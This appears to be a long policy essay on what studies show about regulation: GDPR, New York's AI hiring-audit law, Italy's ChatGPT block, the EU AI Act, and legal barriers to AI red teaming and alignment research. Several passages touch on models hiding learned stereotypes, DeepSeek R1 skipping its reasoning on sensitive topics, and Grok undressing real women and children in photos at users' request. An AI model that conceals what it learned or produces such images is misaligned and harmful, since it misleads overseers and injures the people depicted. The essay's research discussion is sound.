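The evidence on apps conflicts. According to the NBER summary, the GDPR made European apps less intrusive. Kollnig and colleagues looked for tracking code in nearly two million Android apps from before and after the law and reported little change (*Before and After GDPR*, 2021). Both findings could be right, since a developer can stop asking for a user's location and leave the advertising trackers in place.

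On this evidence, the GDPR improved privacy a little, was expensive, and did not backfire. Whether it was worth the cost depends on how much Europeans value the added privacy, which none of these studies measured.

### A hiring law that employers could opt out of

New York City's Local Law 144 applies directly to AI. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) called the law the most developed of the audit mandates it reviewed. Since July 2023, employers that use an automated tool to choose among job applicants have had to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8.

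The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined this phrase in its rules to mean that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

The table applies this test to three invented employers that use the same software. None of them lets the software overrule a human decision.

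| Employer | Weight of software score | Weight of interview | Weight of written test | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 30% | Yes |
| B | 33% | 34% | 33% | No |
| C | 50% | 50% | Not used | No |

Employer C gives the software more influence than employer A does, but only A has to publish an audit. Many employers have no written weights, so a manager or lawyer can decide that the interview matters most. Nobody outside the company can check that decision, and the law provides no formal way to challenge it.

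*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on the public comments, which showed that industry lobbying had shaped the definition. As a result, the law applied to fewer employers. The council passed the law in late 2021, and the department issued its final rules in April 2023 after two rounds of comments and two delays.

### Looking for the audits

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to find out how many employers had complied. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students trained to act as job seekers searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted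 an audit.

The study can't show that 95% were breaking the law. An employer with no public audit may use no such tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may also have done an audit and kept the results private. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law.

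The researchers also contacted the employers. Only 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. It is unclear whether this helped or hurt applicants, because no law requires employers to publish the impact ratios of their human recruiters.

The sample was limited mostly to companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants. But a broader search also found few audits. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law. They found 44 reports, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report had found that more than 98% of these companies used software to manage applications,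 though not all such software would meet even a broad definition of the tools the law covers.

The audits that employers did publish were nearly all reassuring. In the Cornell sample, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below the 0.8 warning level in federal guidance. The software may be that fair, but employers also had a strong reason to publish only good results. Local Law 144 does not prohibit a low ratio, but a rejected applicant's lawyer could use one as evidence in a federal discrimination suit. Such a suit can cost much more than the city's fine, which is at most $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 for a violation that lasts a year. An employer with a bad audit could therefore save money by hiding it, even if the city found out and imposed the fine.

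A *safe harbour*, a legal promise not to punish specified conduct, could have reduced this problem. For example, Congress might have barred plaintiffs from using an audit against an employer that published it promptly and fixed the fault. Pilots who reported mistakes to NASA got this kind of promise. But New York City can't grant immunity from federal law, and no federal agency offered it.

Missing data make the published ratios even less reassuring. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools' ratios could fall below 0.8 after accounting for applicants whose race or sex the employer did not know. In the earlier example, the women's ratio was exactly 0.8. If there were also 30 rejected applicants of unknown sex, and all of them were women, the true selection rate for women would be 40 out of 130, and their ratio would be 0.62.

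### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the city's enforcement "ineffective." The department relied on complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. Few job seekers would have known to call, because applicants who receive no notice cannot know that software ranked them.

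The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. All 32 came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of companies that had published audits. So the city scrutinised only employers that had admitted the law applied to them. An employer that declared itself exempt avoided the cost of an audit and the risk of an inspection.

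The department agreed to carry out 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, says the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, whose early priorities include algorithmic decisions. Investigators could ask employer B how it arrived at 34% for the interview, but they could do nothing against employer C without a change to the rules.

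### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. The order was unexpected, which created something close to a natural experiment. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They estimated that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered.

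Italians had found ways around the block. Google searches for tools that bypass internet restrictions rose, and so did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that most of the harm came from the disruption while people adapted. They couldn't tell how many of the programmers in the sample got around the block, because searches and Tor connections don't identify people.

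Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), makes the first result look less solid. It used data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and measured the quality of their code as well as the quantity. After the block, less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Beginners may have been wasting time on faulty suggestions from the ChatGPT of early 2023. Models are much better now, so a similar block would probably have a different effect, and neither estimate is a good guide to it.

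OpenAI restored access on 28 April after explaining more clearly how it used personal data, giving Europeans a form to refuse the use of their data in training, and adding an age check. Some of these changes also benefited people outside Italy. Any privacy gain came from the conditions for lifting the block. Italians who evaded the block while it lasted were still sending their questions to the same company.

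### What managers say they would do

An experiment can avoid the problem of finding a comparison group. In *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, Yong Suk Lee, Benjamin Larsen and colleagues (2019) surveyed more than a thousand American managers and randomly assigned some to first read about possible AI regulation. Each of these managers read about a broad law on algorithms, rules from a particular agency, existing law or data privacy, while the control group read nothing about AI regulation.

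Those who had read about regulation said they would adopt AI in fewer parts of their business. They also considered its safety and transparency more important. When asked how they would divide an AI budget, they gave a larger share to planning a strategy and a smaller share to training employees and buying software. Because the answers are shares of a budget, they don't show whether total spending would change.

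Because of randomisation, the text probably caused the different answers, but that doesn't make those answers good predictions. A manager who has just read about a safety law may call safety important because the subject is on her mind or because it seems the proper thing to say. She also answers without pressure from a competitor already using AI or advice from a lawyer who has read the law's definitions. In New York, 23 of 26 employers said that a real rule did not apply to them, and the experiment had no equivalent of that answer. Real companies might therefore cut back on AI less than the managers predicted, and also do less to improve its safety.

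### The EU's AI Act

No sound study has yet measured the effect of the EU's AI Act on companies or research. The Act became law in 2024, but its bans and duties begin in stages, and in 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Even the rules already in force are hard to study, because developers outside Europe must follow them if they sell there and so make a poor control group. The boom in AI investment has also affected the United States and Europe very differently, so a gap between European and American start-ups since 2024 could have many causes. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so any effect on academic laboratories would mostly be indirect.

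Most cited figures for the Act's cost are forecasts. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the cost figures behind this prediction, replied that the think tank had applied a worst-case estimate far too widely.

Surveys have a different weakness, which is that companies can gain from the answers they give. When the appliedAI Institute asked 113 European AI start-ups in 2022 whether the Act would treat their systems as high-risk, about a third thought so, while the European Commission had assumed 5 to 15%. Companies that want a milder law gain by saying before it passes that it will cover them, but once it applies they gain by saying that it doesn't. A survey taken now would therefore be hard to compare with the one from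 2022.

### Closing a loophole has a price

New York could have avoided null compliance by covering every tool that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer gives the result. It could also have required each employer to file a short statement on whether it uses such a tool. A clerk could then identify a missing statement as a violation, and an investigator could prove that a filed statement was false. Gerchick and colleagues recommend collecting audits centrally in a standard format, which would also prevent employers from replacing last year's results with this year's on the same web page, as some have done.

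But a broader definition would bring in small employers with simple software. The GDPR covers almost anyone who handles personal data, and the studies of apps and start-ups suggest that newcomers bore much of the cost. A legislature can reduce this conflict by placing the duty on the companies that sell hiring software. One audit of a widely used product could then serve thousands of employers, and nobody would have to determine how much weight each employer gives to an interview. New York City regulated employers because it lacked power over sellers based elsewhere, but a state or national government would have less reason to do so.

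Audits of the product would miss some of what happens when an employer uses it on its own applicants, and Laufer's model gives a reason not to put all the duties on one company in a supply chain. Still, a tester can examine a product without relying on the seller's account of its customers' decisions. The GDPR's effects persisted in advertising, where regulators were paying the most attention, which suggests that such checks also matter after the first few months.

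## How rules can hinder or help alignment research

App developers and start-ups bore much of the cost of the GDPR. Critics of AI regulation fear a more dangerous outcome, in which rules meant to make AI safe hold back alignment research. Rules that did this could make AI less safe even if every company obeyed them.

Critics expect some rules to hinder alignment research. A government might require a procedure that doesn't make AI safer, and companies would move their safety staff onto it. It might forbid biased answers, which would lead developers to train models to hide what they have learned. Licences and paperwork could drive out small teams, and subsidies could attract people who want the money more than a solution. Research might also continue in secret or move to places where developers care less about safety.

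### Four stories about regulation

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, illustrates similar fears with four short stories. In one, an engineer suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities and wants to study them. Her manager tells her to fix a fault in its face recognition instead, because a fictional federal agency won't approve the model until she does. Everyone involved knows the agency's rules are out of date. In another, the same agency refuses a small team the computing power for a harmless experiment in *interpretability*, the study of how a model works inside. It approves enormous requests from AI companies and defence contractors, whose applications fit its forms.

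In the third story, the United States bans nearly all AI work. The work continues in countries less concerned about safety, and the danger returns within four years. The safety research that Americans did on weak systems in the meantime is almost useless. In the last story, the government requires a licence for any model trained with a lot of computation. This eliminates useful open-source models, and three companies end up making more than half of the country's manufactured goods.

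1a3orn doesn't expect all of this to happen, and deliberately made some of the stories incompatible, but predicts that more than one of these patterns will appear if heavy regulation passes. As evidence, 1a3orn cites the ethics boards that review research on people, and exemptions from environmental review that help oil and gas projects more than many renewable ones. 1a3orn also advises readers who think of a fix for one story to check whether the fix would have a similar fault. Legislators could use that advice, but it makes the argument hard to test, because a critic can always suppose that the next fix will fail too. Actual cases of laws obstructing safety research are a better guide. The clearest involves criminal laws written before generative AI existed.

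### Testing for abuse images

Developers usually look for a dangerous ability by *red teaming*, which means trying to make a model misbehave and inspecting the result. According to *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026), they can't lawfully do this for child sexual abuse images in the United States and several other countries, where even an unsuccessful attempt to generate one is illegal, whatever the motive.

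Stanford researchers interviewed 52 people, including police officers, legislators and staff at online platforms, and concluded that legal risk was hindering these tests at mainstream AI companies (Stanford Cyber Policy Center, *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). Many of the 52 worked in schools or law enforcement, so only some could have known what AI companies test. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports more direct testimony from David Rust-Smith, an engineer at the child-safety charity Thorn. He told her that his team would do more of this research itself but couldn't tell which parts were legally risky. When one of Thorn's own models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to store the images.

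Removing abusive images from the training data does not fully replace testing, because a model that can draw children and naked adults may be able to combine the two. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani that her team had removed about 94% of the training images of one concept and found that the model could still combine it with another. Developers therefore need to check whether the filtering worked, but the usual way of checking is a crime.

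This is a documented case of a law obstructing safety research, although nobody has counted the tests that companies didn't run or measured how much safer their models would otherwise be. It is also an argument against inaction, because the law is already in force and will keep obstructing research if the legislature passes no AI laws.

The prohibition has encouraged some research too. People often adapt an image model with a *LoRA*, a small file that changes the model's behaviour without replacing it, and offenders share LoRAs that produce abuse images. Suriyakumar and colleagues wanted to recognise these files without producing a picture. Their method has four steps:

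1. Attach the file to the image model and feed in random noise.
2. Record the activity in the model's inner layers while it processes the noise, and never turn the result into an image.
3. Repeat this with 1,024 random inputs and average the recordings.
4. Give the averages to a simple classifier that has learned to separate harmful files from harmless ones.

They developed the method on 1,000 LoRAs trained on ordinary images and 1,000 trained on legal adult pornography. They then tested it on abuse-image LoRAs through organisations with legal authority to handle them. Zewe reports in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* that it identified the abusive ones with 100% accuracy. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) describes another team's method, which needs less computation because it examines the numbers in the file without running the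 model. Suriyakumar and colleagues had found that simple classifiers of raw numbers sometimes scored higher than their own method. But those classifiers partly recognised which collection of images a LoRA had been trained on, which might not help with a new collection.

The law was only one reason for this work. Websites that host LoRAs also receive far too many for people to test by hand, and looking at the results is distressing. The method detects files that somebody trained directly on abusive material, but it doesn't reveal whether a developer's general-purpose model could produce such images. So the law encouraged research that only partly replaces the research it prevents.

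### Britain's authorised testers

In November 2025 the British government accepted that developers had a problem. Its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) describes companies as "legally blocked" from these tests or at significant legal risk if they run them. The government proposed a *technology testing defence* as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament.

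The defence depends on ministers, who must first write regulations and get Parliament's approval. They can then authorise particular testers, attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw permission. A tester who breaks the conditions may be fined. According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and gets them removed. The bill already contained a narrower power to permit tests of tools made for generating child abuse images. The amendment extended it to technology in general, and to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

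In the earlier formula, *q* was already high, and the amendment raised *v* without changing *q* much. It also kept another part of the bill from making the problem worse. The resulting law, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a tool adapted to produce child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. A researcher who downloads such a tool to study it could be at risk. The Act offers a defence to people working to prevent or detect crime, but they would have to prove it in court, so authorisation in advance is much more useful to a company's lawyers.

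The reform is still incomplete. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police forces, reports that the bill became law on 29 April 2026 and that only some provisions took effect in June. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), an official factsheet, says ministers have the power to create the testing defence through regulations. A company therefore gains no protection until ministers have made those regulations and authorised the company.

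### The American stalemate

Riana Pfefferkorn, one of the Stanford researchers, has proposed a similar safe harbour for the United States. She told Mithani that Congress could pass a short law, or the Justice Department could publish a letter promising not to prosecute testers. A letter would be quicker, but a later administration could withdraw it. Arkansas has exempted testers from its own law, but federal prosecutors could still charge them. Pfefferkorn suggested limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors to keep offenders from posing as testers.

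Companies can also make private arrangements with the government. Much of the knowledge needed to judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon is secret, so Anthropic has had the US National Nuclear Security Administration test its models since 2024. Pfefferkorn objected to private agreements with the Justice Department because each company would need its own, and a small developer is unlikely to get one.

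In Congress she heard the argument that safer testing would help large technology companies, when they deserved punishment instead. Around the start of 2026, users got xAI's chatbot Grok to undress real women and children in photographs. Pfefferkorn renewed her proposal in CNA's *There's one easy solution to the AI porn problem*. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Senate responded by unanimously passing the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue. It may well be a good law, but the 2023 commenter could fairly point out that public anger led the Senate to approve a new liability sooner than an exemption for the people trying to prevent the harm.

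The political obstacle can be overcome. Pfefferkorn's team had also found that police were losing cases because companies could delete evidence too soon after reporting abuse images. In May 2024 a short law, which had passed the Senate without objection, extended the time companies must keep that evidence to a year. Her research may not have led to the law, but it shows that Congress can agree on a technical fix even on an emotional subject.

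### Testing other people's models

Researchers outside the companies face more legal worries. Most use the leading models through ordinary accounts, and the terms of service forbid many of the inputs safety tests require. A company can close a researcher's account or sue. Researchers may also fear the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that these risks change what researchers study and publish. Some delay publishing their findings or share them only with friends. Others choose milder tests, such as testing text instead of disturbing images. Companies offered some researchers special access, but there was a strong impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI made getting it more likely.

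The evidence for these effects comes from informal discussions among the paper's 23 authors and their colleagues, who wanted the protection they were recommending. The companies had closed the accounts of good-faith researchers without warning or a chance to appeal, and at least one suspension is documented. But Longpre and colleagues cite more than a dozen studies in which outsiders found serious weaknesses in released models, so the deterrent was far from complete.

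They asked companies for two promises. A *legal* safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed agreed rules for reporting flaws. A *technical* safe harbour would keep companies from closing those researchers' accounts. Universities or charities could vouch for researchers, or the company could give suspended researchers a proper appeal. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter supporting the idea, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

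An attempt to get legal protection for research into whether AI systems are trustworthy failed in 2024. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to break the technical locks on copyrighted works, but the Library of Congress, which includes the Copyright Office, grants exemptions every three years. NTIA, the federal agency that advises on these exemptions, supported enabling the research, but the Library refused to exempt it. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), an official explained that the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

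The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the reasoning behind the Office's refusal, which was that researchers didn't need an exemption because the law didn't cover them. If the Office was right, some researchers may have avoided lawful work out of fear of a statute that didn't apply to them. A clear official statement could have helped them without any change in the law.

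Private firms have since tried to fill part of the gap. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which connects organisations with people who look for flaws in their software, announced a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI testing. CyberScoop describes it as an extension of a 2022 Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith security researchers. But adoption is voluntary, and companies with embarrassing flaws have the least reason to adopt it.

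### Cooperation between rivals

Competition law may also discourage safety work. The Sherman Act forbids American companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers jointly pause certain work when a test reveals a dangerous ability, and identified competition law as a possible obstacle. A court could see such a pause as an agreement to limit output.

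AI companies that agree to cooperate on safety might still violate antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. But antitrust law can also protect safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. A blanket exemption for AI companies that say they are cooperating on safety would make a similar conspiracy easier.

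For now, the harm from competition law is mostly a prediction. There is no known case of a competition authority punishing AI companies for safety cooperation, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Exchanging test results is much less legally risky than agreeing to delay a product, because customers lose nothing. Governments could clarify which other kinds of cooperation are allowed. American competition authorities did this for cybersecurity in 2014, when they said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law.

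### Required procedures

A well-documented case supports 1a3orn's example of ethics boards. Peter Pronovost and colleagues asked intensive-care units in Michigan to follow a short checklist when inserting tubes into patients' veins, and reported in 2006 that infections had fallen by up to 66%. In 2007 a federal office that protects research subjects decided that the project had needed fuller ethical review and patients' consent, and the team stopped collecting data. The surgeon Atul Gawande criticised the decision in the New York Times, and in early 2008 the office let the work continue. A rule meant to protect patients had interrupted research that was protecting them, but public criticism led officials to correct their interpretation within months.

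A required AI safety test could encourage capabilities research even if the rule didn't look foolish. Richard Ren and colleagues found in *Safetywashing* (2024) that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability. If a law rewarded high scores on such a benchmark, a company could comply by doing more capabilities research and describe the spending as safety work.

Companies might also avoid the procedure. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* predicts that companies will present a dangerous new model as a slightly improved old one, much as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. Boeing wanted to spare airlines expensive pilot training and concealed information from the FAA about a new flight-control system, which contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

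The American AI Security Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in November 2026, could create the same incentive. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the bill would require a government review before a covered model's first release and again after a "substantial" modification. A developer could save at least a month by calling its modification minor. Legislators could reduce this temptation by defining "substantial" by test results instead of the developer's description, although the tests would have to be good.

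### Required answers

Rules about what a model may say could make its outputs less informative about what it has learned. Training that developers adopted voluntarily has already had this effect. In a 2025 study, Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues tested eight language models trained to avoid prejudice. The models gave acceptable answers to direct questions about race and sex, but showed widespread stereotypes when asked to pair words or choose between people for a task. An inspector who asked only the direct questions would have missed these stereotypes.

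China has the most detailed official requirements. Its 2023 rules require providers of public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical document added numerical tests for this. The provider needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second.

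This kind of training appears to affect more than the final answer. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) examined a version of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. On politically sensitive subjects, it often skipped the reasoning and produced what looked like a memorised official response. DeepSeek has not disclosed exactly how it trained for these answers, so the rules are a likely but unproven cause. Penalising a model's stated reasoning can make that reasoning less informative, so a well-meant rule against harmful text could deprive researchers of evidence about how a model reached its answer.

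The damage to research within China may be limited, because the 2023 rules don't apply to organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public. But foreign researchers usually study the public version.

The American order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, is much narrower. It requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral, but doesn't regulate what companies sell to anyone else. It also lets a company meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing the instructions it gives the model or its test results. Disclosure is better for research than a list of approved answers. But developers may want one model for all customers and train it to satisfy whichever officials are in office. Nobody has yet documented an effect on alignment research.

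### Licences, small teams and relocation

The US federal government doesn't require AI licences, so predictions about them there remain untested. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 sets up voluntary testing and states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk. A Senate draft bill would go further by letting the government stop the release of unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

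Under the House bill, for example, the National Security Agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to review a model for abilities useful in cyberattacks or in making chemical, biological or radiological weapons. An academic team that studies models already on the market would not have to apply for anything, but it might have to wait two months longer for each new model. A non-profit that wanted to release a powerful open model for other researchers would need lawyers and staff to deal with the agency.

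The EU's AI Act addresses the fear about small teams. It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and it also exempts research, testing and development on any AI system before the system goes on the market. The second exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A laboratory could therefore deliberately train a deceptive model to study it, but would have to check its legal position before testing the model on the public.

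An exemption for researchers doesn't help them if a company won't give them the model. When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, its licence denied anyone based in the EU the right to use the versions that process images directly, so researchers there couldn't study models that were available to Americans. Meta had earlier complained that European regulation was unpredictable, and press reports traced the complaint mainly to the GDPR's rules on training data. The restriction was a response to a privacy law, though, and may have been partly a bargaining tactic.

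Researchers can also move. In 2001 Roger Pedersen, a stem-cell scientist in San Francisco, left for Cambridge in England while the US government was deciding whether to fund research on embryonic stem cells. Britain required every embryo laboratory to have a licence, but it also gave scientists clear permission and public money. One scientist's move can't show where AI researchers would go, but it suggests that they may care as much about certainty and funding as about how strict the law is. 1a3orn's story about emigration is most plausible for a near-total ban, which would leave researchers with no work to do at home.

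### Rules that create data and demand

Regulation can also help alignment research by giving researchers information that companies would prefer to keep private. Disclosure rules can require companies to reveal test results and accidents, and whistleblower protections make it safer for employees to correct a misleading account. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may choose to sign, asks developers of the most capable models to give independent evaluators free access, including to versions with few safeguards and to the model's written reasoning, where it exists. Such access could help an outside researcher more than a promise not to sue.

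Required evaluations can also create demand for alignment research. If a developer has to show that its model behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, it will pay for methods of finding out, and specialists will have a reason to develop them, just as exhaust limits gave engineers a reason to improve catalytic converters. But this works only if regulators can recognise a poor method. New York's hiring law brought auditors customers but created little demand for audits that find problems, and companies could treat alignment tests the same way.

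Public money avoids some of these difficulties. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute and its partners announced a £15 million fund for outside alignment research. The American spending package that Lau and colleagues described in January 2026 provided at least $55 million for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to work on measuring AI. It also allowed up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, and $30 million for a programme that gives researchers computing power.

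Critics who expect governments to subsidise the wrong work have some evidence from the same agency. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had dropped references to AI safety from its instructions to scientists working with the US AI Safety Institute, as the Center was then called, and had asked them to reduce "ideological bias". Public funding had continued after a change of government, but its purpose had shifted. Spreading money across several countries and independent funders would limit the damage from any one such change.

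### Is alignment research more fragile?

Critics doubt that a rule could slow capabilities research without hurting alignment research more, because alignment research is smaller and depends on fewer people. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated in *Still a drop in the bucket* (2024) that about 2% of AI articles were about safety. Around 40% of these had American authors, so American law matters a great deal to this research.

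But research can also fall outside a law because it is small. The table is a rough guide to which rules affect which kinds of work.

| Work | Who mostly does it | Computing power | Rules that could obstruct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the most capable models | A few companies | Enormous | Compute thresholds, licences, reviews before release |
| Alignment work on those models before release | The same companies | Large, but a small share of the total | The same rules, and procedures that take up safety staff's time |
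| Testing released models | Universities, charities and individuals, as well as companies | Small | Terms of service, hacking law, laws against certain images |
| Studying the inside of open models | Mostly universities, charities and individuals | Small to moderate | Restrictions on releasing open models |
| Theory | Individuals and small groups | Almost none | Hardly any |

Compute thresholds are very unlikely to cover small teams. The largest model that Suriyakumar and colleagues examined has 12 billion parameters. If each of their 1,024 random inputs takes 50 steps, and each step takes about 10^14 operations, checking one LoRA takes about 5 × 10^18 operations. A law with a threshold of 10^26 operations covers only training runs at least about 20 million times as large. But hacking laws and terms of service have no minimum size, so they can deter a graduate student with a laptop.

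A rule that slows both capabilities and alignment research can still be useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at today's pace dangerous AI is 8 years away and a reliable way to align it is 10 years away, which is 2 years too late. A rule that slows capabilities research by 25% and alignment research by 10% moves those times to 10.7 and 11.1 years, and cuts the gap to about 5 months. If the rule slows both by 25%, the gap grows to 2.7 years. When capabilities research slows by 25%, the gap narrows only if alignment research slows by less than about 21%. The critics therefore don't need to show that a rule would slow alignment research more than capabilities research, because in this example slowing it nearly as much is enough to make the rule useless.

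Alignment researchers inside the large companies are the hardest group to protect, because a rule that slows their employer may slow them too, and much of their work requires the newest models. Even without regulation, they may not get the resources they need. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on aligning AI smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that year that the team had never received the promised computing power.

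## Frontier AI laws as a test of steering, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, American legislatures have passed bills aimed at *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The history of these bills is unusually good evidence on whether regulation can be steered, because the drafts, amendments and many of the lobbying letters are public. Anyone can see which clauses changed and sometimes who wanted the change.

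### What voters asked for

In 2026 researchers ran a conjoint experiment on AI policy in seven countries. Participants chose between policy packages whose features varied at random, and the researchers worked out from the choices how much each feature mattered. This method makes people give up one thing to get another, whereas an ordinary poll lets them support everything. Participants strongly supported regulating AI. They generally put safety ahead of innovation, and preferred public oversight to self-regulation and international rules to national ones.

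The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely US voters, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. The institute, which campaigns for regulation of advanced AI, ran the poll itself. A lopsided result is unsurprising because the poll's description of the standards mentioned bioweapons and AI that evades human control, while the alternative put all responsibility on users.

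A question about data centres is more informative. When the alternative to a ban was a local data centre built under no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted the ban. When the alternative was a data centre with safeguards, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the data centre. Many people who support a blunt measure will therefore accept a more specific one if somebody offers it. The poll can't show whether they would recognise a badly written safeguard.

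In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and gained six governorships. Lau and colleagues report that many candidates had promised to act on data centres or digital surveillance. A limit on data centres may protect a town's water and electricity, but it does little about dangerous models unless it makes computing power scarce everywhere, because a company can build in the next county.

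Most new AI law is also about subjects other than catastrophic risk. State legislators had introduced more than 1,800 AI-related bills in 46 states by July 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes dozens of AI and privacy bills that California's legislature passed on the last day of its session. Those that became law include a ban on firing workers solely on the basis of an automated decision, and protections for children who use companion chatbots. Only California, New York and Illinois have broad laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, and Connecticut has a narrower one.

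Counting laws understates the importance of those three laws. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they can't easily follow California's rules for some customers and ignore them for others. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests the state requirements could become a national standard in practice. Public pressure has produced a lot of regulation on other subjects and only a few laws on catastrophic risk, though those few may matter a great deal.

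### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It covered models whose training cost over $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations, a *compute threshold* meant to identify the most powerful systems. The bill would have required developers to take precautions before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

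Wiener softened the bill that August, partly in response to requests from Anthropic. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based more firmly on evidence, though he said California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

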